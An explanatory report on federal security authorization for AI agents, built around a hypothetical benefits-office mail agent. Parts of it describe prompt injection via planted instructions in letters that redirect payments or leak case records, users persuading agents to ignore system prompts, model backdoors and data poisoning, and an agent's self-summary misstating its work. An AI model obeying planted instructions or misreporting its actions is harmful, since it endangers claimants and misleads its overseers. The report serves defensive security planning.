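# Security authorization and control assurance for AI agents whose behaviour varies

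## What security authorization is and what an AI agent changes

Security authorization is the procedure by which a government organization decides whether an information system may run. In the United States, a federal agency may not put a system into use until a senior manager, the authorizing official, has reviewed the evidence about its security and accepted the remaining risk in writing. This signed decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO). The duty comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which requires agencies to base their security programmes on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the procedure. According to NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the procedure suits any type of system or technology,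 so an AI agent goes through it just as a payroll database does.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it plan, use tools and act on the results. Agencies that pay benefits have begun to look at agents. The Social Security Administration recently asked industry for advice on an AI strategy that includes them, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

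Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to handle its incoming mail, which amounts to 2,000 messages a day. The agent reads each message, looks up the case record, sends a reply and, if the message calls for it, files a request to change the claimant's bank details. Two serious failures are possible. The agent could send a case record to the wrong person, or it could redirect a claimant's payment to someone else's account. At this volume, a failure that happens once in 10,000 messages happens about every five days.

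### Who does what

People in three roles carry out most of the process. The system owner is the official responsible for buying or building, running, maintaining and retiring the system. In the benefits office this might be the head of the correspondence service. The owner writes the security plan, gives the assessor access and documents, and puts together the file on which the decision is based.

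The assessor is the person, team or outside body that checks whether the safeguards work. The authorizing official decides how independent the assessor must be. NIST lets the system owner respond to the assessor's findings with explanations or rebuttals in an addendum, but the addendum does not change the findings.

The authorizing official usually controls the system's budget or answers for the mission it supports, and so has something to lose whether the system is approved or refused. The official can delegate almost all the daily work to a designated representative, but must make the decision and sign it personally. In federal agencies, only government personnel can hold the role, so one contractor may build the mail agent and another may test it, but neither can accept its risk for the office.

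### The seven steps

The framework has one preparatory step and six main ones. An agency normally takes them in order the first time, though NIST allows it to return to earlier steps or work on several at once.

1. Prepare. The agency assigns the roles, settles how much risk it will tolerate and draws the authorization boundary, the line around the components that one authorization covers. The next step receives a defined system and a yardstick for its risk.

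2. Categorize. The system owner works out how much harm would follow if outsiders saw the system's information, if someone corrupted it, or if it became unavailable. The result is an impact level. The guide for staff at the agency behind Medicare and Medicaid, CMS's *Authorization to Operate (ATO)*, has three levels: low, moderate and high. An office that holds bank details and pays people's living costs would have trouble defending "low".

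3. Select. A control is a safeguard, technical or organizational, that a system must have, such as a limit on who can open a record, a log of every change, or a rule that a second person approves a payment. NIST keeps a large catalogue of them, SP 800-53, which NIST last updated in August 2025. The impact level leads to a baseline, a ready-made starting set of controls for systems at that level, and the owner then adds, drops or adjusts controls to fit the risks of the particular system. This step hands on a security plan that lists the chosen controls.

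4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place, and the owner records in the plan how each one works in this system. The assessor now has a running system and a description to hold it against.

5. Assess. The assessor examines each control on three counts: whether the engineers implemented it correctly, whether it operates as intended, and whether it produces the desired outcome. The findings go into an assessment report. The owner repairs what is quick to repair, and the assessor tests those controls again and adds the new results without deleting the old. For weaknesses that will take longer, the owner writes a plan of action and milestones, which sets out the tasks, the resources they need and the dates for finishing them. At CMS, a team has 25 days to deal with a problem that penetration testers (people hired to attack the system) have found. After that it needs such a plan.

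6. Authorize. The owner assembles the authorization package from the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and the plan of action and milestones, with an executive summary on top. The authorizing official studies it, consults the agency's risk managers and grants or refuses the authorization. What passes to the last step is a decision with conditions attached and, in most cases, an expiry date.

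7. Monitor. While the system runs, its owner and assessors keep checking the controls, record changes to the system and its surroundings, and report to the authorizing official, who can order a return to any earlier step. Some agencies renew at fixed intervals (every three years at CMS, or after a major change), and others keep an authorization in force through continuous monitoring.

The authorizing official relies on the package because they will rarely have tested anything in person. If the assessor did not examine a control, or examined it in a way that cannot support a conclusion, the package will show a gap or, worse, list the control as satisfied. This danger is greater with an agent, and the package needs kinds of evidence that a conventional system does not require.

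### A decision to accept risk

NIST's glossary defines an authorization to operate (ATO) as a management decision to authorize operation and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation, based on an agreed set of controls. An ATO does not certify that a system is safe, because some risk always remains after the controls are applied. The official decides whether the agency can accept this residual risk.

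A system can therefore hold a valid ATO while its assessment report lists known weaknesses. Some of them will be in the plan of action and milestones with a repair date. The official may accept others, and NIST does not require an entry in the plan for those, although the finding stays in the report. The signature means that a named person with the authority to do so judged the remaining risk tolerable for this use and under these conditions.

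An authorizing official may set conditions that limit the number of users, the hours of operation or the functions that are switched on. The official may also authorize a system for only a short period, so that staff can test it in its real surroundings. For the mail agent, an official might allow replies to general questions for two months and keep the payment function off. If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, the official refuses authorization, and a system that is already running has to stop. An official can also withdraw an authorization later, for example when the owner breaks its terms.

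An authorization also belongs to a particular use. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stresses that the process assesses people, procedures and technology together, for one mission. It adds that program managers and vendors often miss this and assume that software with an ATO in one program has permission everywhere. One agency can rely on another's package through a shorter route, which NIST calls an authorization to use, but an official of the second agency must still review that package and accept the risk of its own use. If another department has authorized the same language model for summarizing reports, the benefits office gains something, but much less than it might hope, because nobody in that department asked whether the model sends case records to the right claimant.

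Carroll criticizes the whole process as slow, duplicative and driven by checklists, with assessments that capture a system at a single moment. The brief focuses on military software and relies on documents and practitioners' accounts because Carroll found no usable baseline figures on approval times. Assessing a system at a single moment seems to me the most important problem here, even if delay gets more attention.

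 A snapshot is weaker evidence when the behaviour of the thing in it can differ an hour later.

### The parts of an agent

NIST (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the parts in more detail. The model takes in text and puts out text. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. Tools are what the harness can operate, which in the benefits office means a search of case records, an outgoing mailbox and a form for changing payment details. Memory is stored text, such as notes on earlier letters from the same claimant, that the harness can put before the model again. Reid and colleagues call the software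 for tools and memory the scaffold. For authorization, it makes sense to count the scaffold as part of the harness, because both are ordinary software that an assessor can inspect.

These parts run in a loop of planning, acting and observing. Say a claimant writes that she has moved and changed banks. The model first outputs a plan to find her record and a search request in a set format. The harness runs the search and returns records for two people with the same surname. That result is added to the model's next input, and the model might then output a second search by date of birth or a choice between the two records. Further rounds produce a reply and a request to change the account. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness stops it.

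The model can reach the mailbox and the payment form only through the harness, so the harness can block an action whatever the model outputs, for instance by releasing a record only to the address already on file. But the program does not specify the order of events. A reviewer of a conventional mail system can read every branch, because a programmer wrote each one. An assessor of the agent can list its three tools, but cannot list every sequence in which it might use them or every name, address and sentence it might put into them.

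Reid and colleagues also separate capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is success time after time. A demonstration of the mail agent shows an official its capability, but whether the two serious failures occur depends on its reliability.

### Why the same request can give different results

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a score for every token it could write next. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

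*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

With two candidates whose scores are 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero it picks the highest-scoring candidate without a random draw, so in theory the same input should always give the same text.

In practice it often does not, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and common software changes the order of its additions with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Another user's request at the same moment can therefore slightly shift the scores for the benefits office's letter, which can change the token chosen when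 two are almost tied.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an idea of the size of the effect. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and later splits produced the other variations.

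Both birthplaces are correct, so the same prompt and model can produce different outputs without either being wrong. The long common opening suggests that a short output, such as a search request, will vary less than a full letter. But an agent's outputs become its later inputs, so if the near-tie is between two claimants called Smith, runs that choose differently will deal with different people from then on.

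The same researchers then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers with the new routines, a slowdown of about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version in SGLang, a program for serving models. That version also lets the user fix the seed of the random draw, which makes answers repeatable above temperature zero as well. An agency that runs its own model can accept slower answers to make them repeatable, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on what the provider offers.

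Other causes of variation lie outside the arithmetic, and fixing the random seed does not remove them. Models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt, as Reid and colleagues note, and an agent's prompt is rarely the same twice because it may contain today's date, a quoted earlier letter or a new note from memory. Tool results also change. If a caseworker updates a record at noon, the agent's search at one o'clock returns something that the morning's test did not include. The provider may also replace or adjust the model behind an unchanged product name, or move it to different hardware, so the office can end up with a different agent from the one its assessor tested without changing anything itself. Thinking Machines Lab points out that even a calculation that repeats exactly on one machine can give a different value with another chip or software version.

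### Repeatable does not mean predictable

People discussing "non-deterministic AI" often conflate two properties that an assessor needs to distinguish. The first is variation between runs, where the same input gives different outputs. The second is unpredictability across new inputs, where nobody can say what the system will do with a letter it has not yet received, even if it would do the same thing with that letter every time.

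Either can occur without the other. A fair die varies from throw to throw, yet anyone can state how often a six will come up over the next 10,000 throws. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters, always gives the same string for the same text, but changing one comma produces a string that nobody could have guessed without running the function. A language model with fixed arithmetic and no random draw is somewhat like a hash function. Its behaviour is far more regular, since it mostly treats similar letters similarly, but that claim covers letters that no one has tried, and the model's sensitivity to wording is a reason to doubt it in particular cases.

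The two properties need different tests. An assessor learns about variation between runs by running one letter many times, and about unpredictability by trying many different letters. Suppose a fully repeatable version of the mail agent handles 100 sample letters properly. Running the same 100 again under identical conditions would give the same results, so the assessor would learn nothing new. The agent could still mishandle some of the 2,000 other messages the office will receive the next day.

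Repeatability is still worth having in some systems. Investigators can replay the exact steps that sent a record to the wrong person, and engineers can check a repair against the case that prompted it. But repeatability can also help an attacker. Someone writing to a benefits office may attempt prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. If a letter redirects a payment once, the attacker can expect it to work again on a repeatable agent as long as the surrounding context stays much the same, whereas it may fail the next time on an agent that varies.

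## The authorization boundary and the choice of controls

An assessor cannot test the mail agent until the benefits office has settled which parts belong to it. NIST gives agencies some freedom in drawing the authorization boundary. In the passage of its framework that Rise8's *Policy* reproduces, the elements inside the boundary define the system, and they are "generally under the same direct management". An agency can quickly draw the boundary on that basis for a payroll database in its own server room. With the mail agent, however, a company hosts the language model, another division keeps the case records, and a payments department runs the form for changing bank details. The benefits office directly manages only the software that connects them.

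A boundary drawn around that software alone would give the authorizing official very little information, so the package also has to describe what crosses it. FedRAMP is the federal programme that assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. It expects a provider's boundary diagram to show connections to external services and to account for all federal data and metadata that flow through the service. A similar diagram of the mail agent would show claimants' letters going to the model provider's servers, usually several times per letter, because the harness resends the accumulated text at each round of the loop.

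### The Defense Department's rule for models

Version 2 of the US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer is the hardware or cloud environment that hosts the model and supplies computing power and security monitoring. It has an authorization boundary, goes through the full authorization process and needs an authorization to operate (ATO).

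DoD treats the model as a component and does not give it a separate authorization to operate (ATO). The model goes through a shorter procedure called Assess Only, and the resulting evidence goes into the infrastructure's authorization package. The authorizing official then makes one decision about the whole system. This applies whether the model runs on a local server, in a cloud or in a weapon. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization, but the official makes the final decision on that.

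The rule makes sense because an authorization covers a particular use, and a model has no particular use until someone builds a system around it.

An agent is harder to fit into the two-part scheme. Its harness is ordinary software around the model, so it most sensibly belongs in the infrastructure layer, under the ATO. DoD also holds that authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although they should consider performance figures in their decisions. That separation works for a model that predicts when a truck needs repair. But if the mail agent picks the wrong claimant called Smith, its performance error also discloses someone's case record, so the official cannot leave it to another team.

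DoD expects integrity checks, code review and a list of the model's software components. A team that holds the model's files can attempt all of this, but a customer using a hosted model over the internet has to rely on the provider's documents and its own tests from outside. Under the rule of direct management, a hosted model is outside the boundary, but in DoD's scheme it is part of the larger system. The benefits office is a civilian body and need not follow DoD, but it can satisfy both the rule and the scheme by showing the model as an external service and including the evidence about it in the authorization package.

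The same official remains responsible for the risk whichever way the boundary is drawn. An earlier edition of NIST's control catalogue, quoted in gravidor's *External service providers*, lets agencies require outside providers to carry out every step of the process except authorization.

### The mail agent's boundary

Suppose the office runs the harness in a government cloud and rents the model from a separate company. Inside the boundary are:

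- the harness, with its connectors to the three tools and the rules that allow or block an action
- the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the harness puts before every letter
- the memory store
- the queue in which staff approve changes to bank details
- the agent's credentials and logs.

Everything else is an external connection.

| Connection | Who runs it | What crosses the boundary | What the office must settle |
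|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Cloud company | Everything the harness stores or processes | Which controls the office inherits |
| Model service | Model provider | Letters and case details go out; text and tool requests come back | How long the provider keeps the data, and its notice of model changes |
| Incoming mail | Department's mail service | Letters from anyone, possibly with planted instructions | How the harness separates letters from instructions |
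| Case records | Another division | Searches go out; records come back | Which records one letter justifies opening |
| Outgoing mail | Department's mail service | Replies containing personal data | Which recipients the connector accepts |
| Payment system | Payments department | Requests to change bank details | Who approves a request before it takes effect |
| Identity service | Department's IT staff | The agent's proof of identity | How long credentials last and who can revoke them |
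| Security monitoring | Department's security team | Logs and alerts | How the team recognizes the agent's traffic |

DoD requires an interconnection security agreement for systems outside the boundary. The agreement details the interaction and the authority for it, partly to keep an organization's defenders from mistaking the AI system for an intruder. A single account that opens 2,000 case records a day looks much like data theft to a security team that doesn't know about the agent.

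FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* distinguishes three controls that are easy to confuse. AC-20 covers access to and from external systems, CA-3 covers the agreement between the two owners about the data they exchange, and SA-9 covers the external owner's duties. For the model service, AC-20 governs whether the harness may send it claimants' letters, the CA-3 agreement lists the data sent, and SA-9 covers the provider's promises about storage, reuse and warning of changes.

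The list of connections needs upkeep. In May 2026, American and allied security agencies published guidance that tells organizations to know exactly what an agent can reach before they grant it access, and to revisit that inventory as its reach changes. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, doubts that many agencies could produce such an inventory on demand. Kovalsky works for a security vendor and so has a commercial interest, but gives a good example of the danger. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent connected to its customers' Salesforce databases, and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations. The tokens already carried broad access that hardly anyone reviewed. The mail agent's token for the case records belongs in the inventory for the same reason.

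If the office buys a finished agent instead of renting a model, the harness and memory move to the vendor's side of the drawing. The step-by-step record of what the agent did moves too, as TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out, while the logs of the identity service and the data platforms stay with the customer. The office would then have to enforce its limits in the case-record and payment systems, because it could no longer rely on its own harness.

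### What the office inherits and what it must supply

A system inherits a control when it relies on one that another party runs. Agencies identify many of these inherited controls, called common controls, before they look at any one system. The Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment and Authorization Handbook* (2025), for example, lists common controls before the tasks for an individual system, which include defining the authorization boundary.

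The benefits office can inherit some controls from an assessed cloud service, such as data-centre guards, background checks on the provider's staff, disposal of old disks and repairs to the host machines. None of these depends on what the mail agent does. Other controls are shared between two parties, and NIST calls these hybrid. For example, the cloud company may supply a logging service while the office decides what to log.

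How much a customer can inherit also depends on the sensitivity of the data. DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorization alone for public information, but requires its own additional controls before a cloud service may hold non-public information. A benefits office should check whether the certificate covers bank details at the impact level the office has chosen, and whether it covers the model service or only the platform beneath it.

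No cloud certificate covers the choices that define this particular agent, such as the system prompt, which the office writes itself. The prompt is a weak place to put a safeguard. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They warn that a user can persuade an agent to ignore its prompt. They recommend that the existing access system restrict the search and filter the results before anything reaches the model.

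An instruction in a prompt is a model-dependent control, meaning that its success depends on the model's output. A restricted search is an outside control, meaning that ordinary software or people enforce it whatever the model outputs. The security plan should state which kind each safeguard is, because an assessor has to test the two kinds differently.

The office also sets the tool permissions. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider the most critical pattern for agents to be default-deny, in which the software refuses every tool request that no rule expressly allows. The mail agent might have permission to look up a claim number, reply to the address on file and place a bank change in the approval queue. The harness would refuse everything else, including requests nobody had thought of.

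Their guidance sends high-impact actions to a person however confident the system is. But human approval can also become a weak control. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, warns that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. If one in twenty of 2,000 letters a day concerns bank details, staff have 100 changes to approve, which a small team could examine properly. If staff had to approve all 2,000 replies, they would probably check each one less carefully.

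The mail agent reads untrusted text, holds sensitive data and can send messages to outsiders, a combination the same guidance advises against. An instruction planted in a letter could make the agent send that data out. The office could split the work between two components. One would read the letter and output only a claim number and a category from a fixed list. The other would open the record and fill in a standard reply without seeing the letter. However, unusual letters, where a language model is most useful, would go back to staff.

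### Reading the control catalogue for an agent

In *New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*, presented at a NIST webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) expected the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any software. NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, supports this, since most controls state a result and leave the method open. But someone still has to write down what each result means for an agent. DoD's table for AI development marks access enforcement, information flow, audit content, change control and monitoring as priorities for both the infrastructure and the model.

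Access enforcement (AC-3) requires a system to enforce approved permissions. For the mail agent, this could mean that the case-record system opens only the record matching both the claim number and the date of birth in the letter, and refuses searches by surname. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, describes those who seek access as "users or processes acting on behalf of users". The mail agent has no such user, because no employee has logged in and a letter does not prove who wrote it. Help Net Security reports the rule that an agent should reach only what the person it acts for could reach. This works for an employee's assistant, but it can't be applied to an agent with no such person behind it. The office has to define the agent's permissions itself, for example by giving it a separate account with rights that cover one record and expire when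 the letter is finished.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked the public how organizations might identify agents and how agents differ from other software. After receiving more than 600 responses, it published ten principles on October 27. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them, each agent should have its own identity and minimal, temporary and revocable access, and its permissions should be separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

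Some of the related account controls fit only people. AC-2(1), as reproduced in grokify's *AC*, includes notifying account managers when users are "terminated or transferred". For an agent, the comparable events are a new model, a new tool, a rewritten prompt or the end of a trial, and the security plan should name them. DoD also lists limits on failed log-ons (AC-7) and log-on notices (AC-8) for models. These are reasonable for the staff who log on to a model, but a log-on notice does not restrain the model.

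Information flow (AC-4) governs where data may go after someone has properly obtained it. The outgoing-mail connector could take the recipient's address from the case record, ignore any address in the model's output, and reject a reply that contains a second claim number. Conventional flow rules often rely on a file's source, destination or label. A model's reply is new text without a label, and if the input contained two records, no filter can reliably identify which one a sentence came from. Limiting each run to one record works better than inspecting the reply afterwards.

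An audit record (AU-3) should show what happened, when, where, with what result and who was involved. For every tool request, the harness would log the agent's identifier, the letter, the model version, the exact request, the rule that allowed or blocked it, and the outcome. If the agent uses an employee's account, the log cannot show which of them acted, as FedScoop notes. Because behaviour varies between runs, investigators cannot reconstruct why the agent acted as it did from the letter alone, so the log must also keep the full input to the model, including memory and search results. This log contains a lot of personal data and needs its own protection.

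An agent's own summary of its work is poor evidence of what it did. In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends treating the summary as a claim and relying on the log of the system that received the agent's request. NIST plans to examine how its logging and monitoring guidance should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Under configuration change control (CM-3), an agency reviews and approves changes before it makes them. The office would apply this to the prompt, the tool list, the permission rules, the temperature setting and the model version, so rewriting one sentence of the prompt would need approval, as a code change does. The control works best for software that stays the same between approved changes. A note the agent stores in memory on Monday can alter its output on Tuesday without any change request, and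 a provider can replace a hosted model. The office can reduce the memory problem by limiting stored notes to fixed fields, such as the date of the last letter, instead of free text.

Monitoring (SI-4) could start with plain rules that raise an alert if a run opens more than one record, sends more than one reply or requests a bank change for a letter in another category. Detection tools trained on the behaviour of human staff are less useful, and Help Net Security reports advice to collect at least 30 days of an agent's activity before tuning them. The mail agent would handle 60,000 letters in that time, so at a rate of one serious failure per 10,000 letters, about six would occur before tuning began. That is a strong reason to have the plain rules working on the first day and to keep the payment function off for the first month.

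### NIST's overlays for AI systems

If every agency makes these readings for itself, the results will differ. An overlay, a set of controls and guidance adapted from a standard catalogue to one kind of system, is meant to reduce that work. On August 14, 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper for a series of AI overlays covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents and AI developers. ExecutiveGov reported that the agent example was an office assistant that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows, which is a modest use. The overlays will be voluntary. NIST at first hoped to issue a public draft of one overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

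In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline instead, for discussion at a workshop. The outline covers only predictive AI, with two examples: forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. It also contains the publication plan. NIST (2026) proposed five reports, in this order:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
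| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using agents, single and multiple |

Drafts of the first two were due by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. The other drafts were to follow during 2026 and 2027, with final versions of all five in 2027 if resources allowed.

On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of September 29 required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Earlier documents keep their wording, and the project's five use cases remain. The new abbreviation could cause confusion because SI already stands for "system and information integrity" in the catalogue. SI-4, for example, is the monitoring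 control and has no special connection with AI.

No draft for agents had appeared by early December 2026, when NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only the concept paper and the January outline. The predictive-AI draft planned for June was also missing. The mail agent would fall under the single-agent use case, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes as autonomous decisions and actions with limited human supervision. If the office split the work between two agents, the multi-agent use case would apply. Both use cases belong to 8605D, the last report in the planned order.

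The January outline still gives some idea of what an agent overlay might look like. Its sample text for least privilege (AC-6) assigns minimum access rights to "users, services, models, and pipelines", which removes the assumption that only people need permissions. NIST marks changes to the explanatory discussion for all eleven controls in the sample table. For one control it also marks a change to a setting that agencies choose, but it marks no changes to the requirements. This approach suits controls whose required results make sense for an agent but whose examples do not.

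It may not be enough for every control. The outline also proposes SI-10(3), which requires a system to behave predictably when it receives invalid input. An online form can reject a date in a thirteenth month, but the mail agent has no comparable test for an invalid letter. NIST has asked reviewers whether the overlay needs controls that the catalogue lacks.

The outline is also written for a moderate-impact system that already has the moderate baseline in place, though NIST intends to revisit that assumption. If the benefits office rates its payment function "high", it will need further controls even after the agent overlay is published. Until the overlay is published, the office has to write its own interpretations of the controls into the security plan, where the assessor can test them and the authorizing official can reject them.

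## The evidence an authorizing official asks for

Once the security plan states what each control means for the mail agent, the benefits office has to show that the controls exist and work. Several documents call for evidence about AI beyond the standard authorization package, but only some of them bind the office.

### What is binding and what is advice

The White House budget office, OMB, imposes two binding duties. Circular A-130 requires the authorization itself, and memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, requires testing and an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum's requirements apply to a benefits office but not to intelligence agencies. The memorandum still applied in August 2026, when the government's personnel office based new hiring guidance on it. The renaming order of September 2026 does not require agencies to reissue such documents, according to National Law Review's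 *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

The Defense Department guide that divides an AI system into infrastructure and model is mostly advice. The department describes it as tailoring guidance and best practice, and cites binding policy where it exists. A Defense instruction requires a military system to have a valid authorization, but the system's owner has some choice in how to justify it. The benefits office can still use the guide's evidence list.

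Australia's Digital Transformation Agency likewise describes its addendum on agents, which extends an existing technical standard for government AI, as best-practice guidance. Agencies must still obey the underlying laws and policies. A fourth document, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. *SAFE-AI* gives assessors ready-made questions and has no official force.

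### When testing is compulsory

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's privacy or access to government services. OMB lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including AI that decides requests for benefits. The mail agent can disclose a case record or cut off a claimant's income, so the office would struggle to argue that it falls outside the definition, even though it does not decide claims. If an official concludes that a listed use is not high-impact, the official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

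Agencies differ widely in which AI uses they label high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, which covers an inventory of about 3,600 uses. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) reads the term narrowly. It holds that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an authorized official independently reviews the underlying data and reasoning before adopting the result, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026). FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that, on this reading, AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants would probably escape the extra scrutiny applied to high-impact uses.

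The benefits office could apply the same reasoning to bank changes, since staff approve each one, but only if staff compared the letter with the case record themselves instead of relying on the agent's summary. Even then, the authorizing official would lack useful evidence, because nobody would have measured how many wrong requests staff must catch. The reasoning also does not cover the replies, which go out without review.

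For a high-impact use, OMB requires tests before deployment that reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model must test by other means, such as sending requests to the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Sending requests is better for the mail agent because the office can run its own harness, with its own prompt and tools, and keep its test letters private. If the vendor sees the letters, a later model may do well on them because it was trained on them. OMB's memorandum also lists a check for this problem.

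The impact assessment must cover:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and the model's fitness for the task
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- a schedule for reassessment, and what happens after a significant modification
- costs and savings
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development
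- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

This signature is in addition to the authorizing official's. OMB treats accepting the risk of an AI use as a separate decision from authorizing the system, and encourages agencies to assign the risk decision to someone accountable for the mission outcome. In the benefits office, the head of correspondence might sign the impact assessment while another official signs the authorization to operate (ATO). Each should see the other's file, because a test that shows the agent confusing two claimants is relevant to both decisions.

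Pilots are exempt from these practices if they are limited in scale and time, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. Even then, the agency must apply the practices where practicable, and the pilot still needs an ATO. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Any pilot exemption or waiver should appear in the package, because the official could otherwise mistake missing tests for an oversight.

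### What the package should hold about the model

Besides the list of software components, DoD asks for a model's acquisition source, training background, scan results, cybersecurity test results and change records. The acquisition source identifies who made the model and who resold it. The training background helps the official judge whether someone could have planted harmful data, and the change records show which version each test covered.

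When a scan finds a high or critical flaw, DoD requires administrators to keep repairing the infrastructure. The AI team then retests the model in case the repairs have affected it. If the flaw remains at deployment, the official may refuse authorization or use the plan of action and milestones to justify going ahead. A system without enough evidence can receive only an authorization with conditions, and its plan must list the missing evidence.

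A customer that rents a model depends on the provider for much of this evidence. In December 2025, OMB issued a separate procurement memorandum, M-26-04, to enforce the administration's "unbiased AI" principles. According to *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026), it directs agencies to ask vendors of language models for acceptable use policies, system and data cards, user resources and a way to send feedback. System and data cards are the developer's descriptions of a model, its tests and its data. OMB wanted these documents for reasons other than security, but the office can include them in its package. It should not expect to receive the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, because agencies should avoid terms that compel a vendor to disclose them, as *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) notes.

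Under M-26-04, a vendor that did not develop the model, such as a reseller, may have to disclose the filters, system prompts and fine-tuning it has added, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). A reseller's hidden prompt could conflict with the office's own prompt for the mail agent, and testing the developer's model would not reveal the conflict.

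### Questions for the interview

Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls in NIST's catalogue that AI may affect. For each control, they list questions for an assessor to ask about up to four parts of the system: the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. Each question comes with a sample answer, usually a sentence with blanks for the system owner to fill in. The table applies some of these questions to the mail agent.

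| Control | Question, in short | What counts as an answer | Can the office answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | What may each plugin do? | A list of permissions and the process for granting new ones | Yes |
| AU-2 | Could investigators reconstruct an incident? | The logged events, and why they are sufficient | Yes for the harness, no for the provider's servers |
| SI-10 | What stops instructions hidden in incoming material? | The input checks in use | Yes |
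| SR-2 | Who reviews changes to a model that others maintain? | A review before changes go live | Only if the provider gives notice or keeps old versions available |
| SI-10 | Has anyone tampered with the model's weights? | Hashes or another way to detect changes | No |
| SI-4 | Did anyone poison the training data before purchase? | The detection methods | No |
| SR-3 | Who has held the model on its way to the user? | A record of custody | No, beyond the provider's word |

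The office cannot compute a hash of the model file because it does not have the file. It also cannot say who may alter the model at the provider, how the provider backs it up, or whether training introduced a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Kressel and colleagues expect provider and customer to share the controls on AI services, and want them to agree on exactly who does what. For the questions marked "no", the office can ask the provider for an independent audit or contractual promises, or record the answer as unknown.

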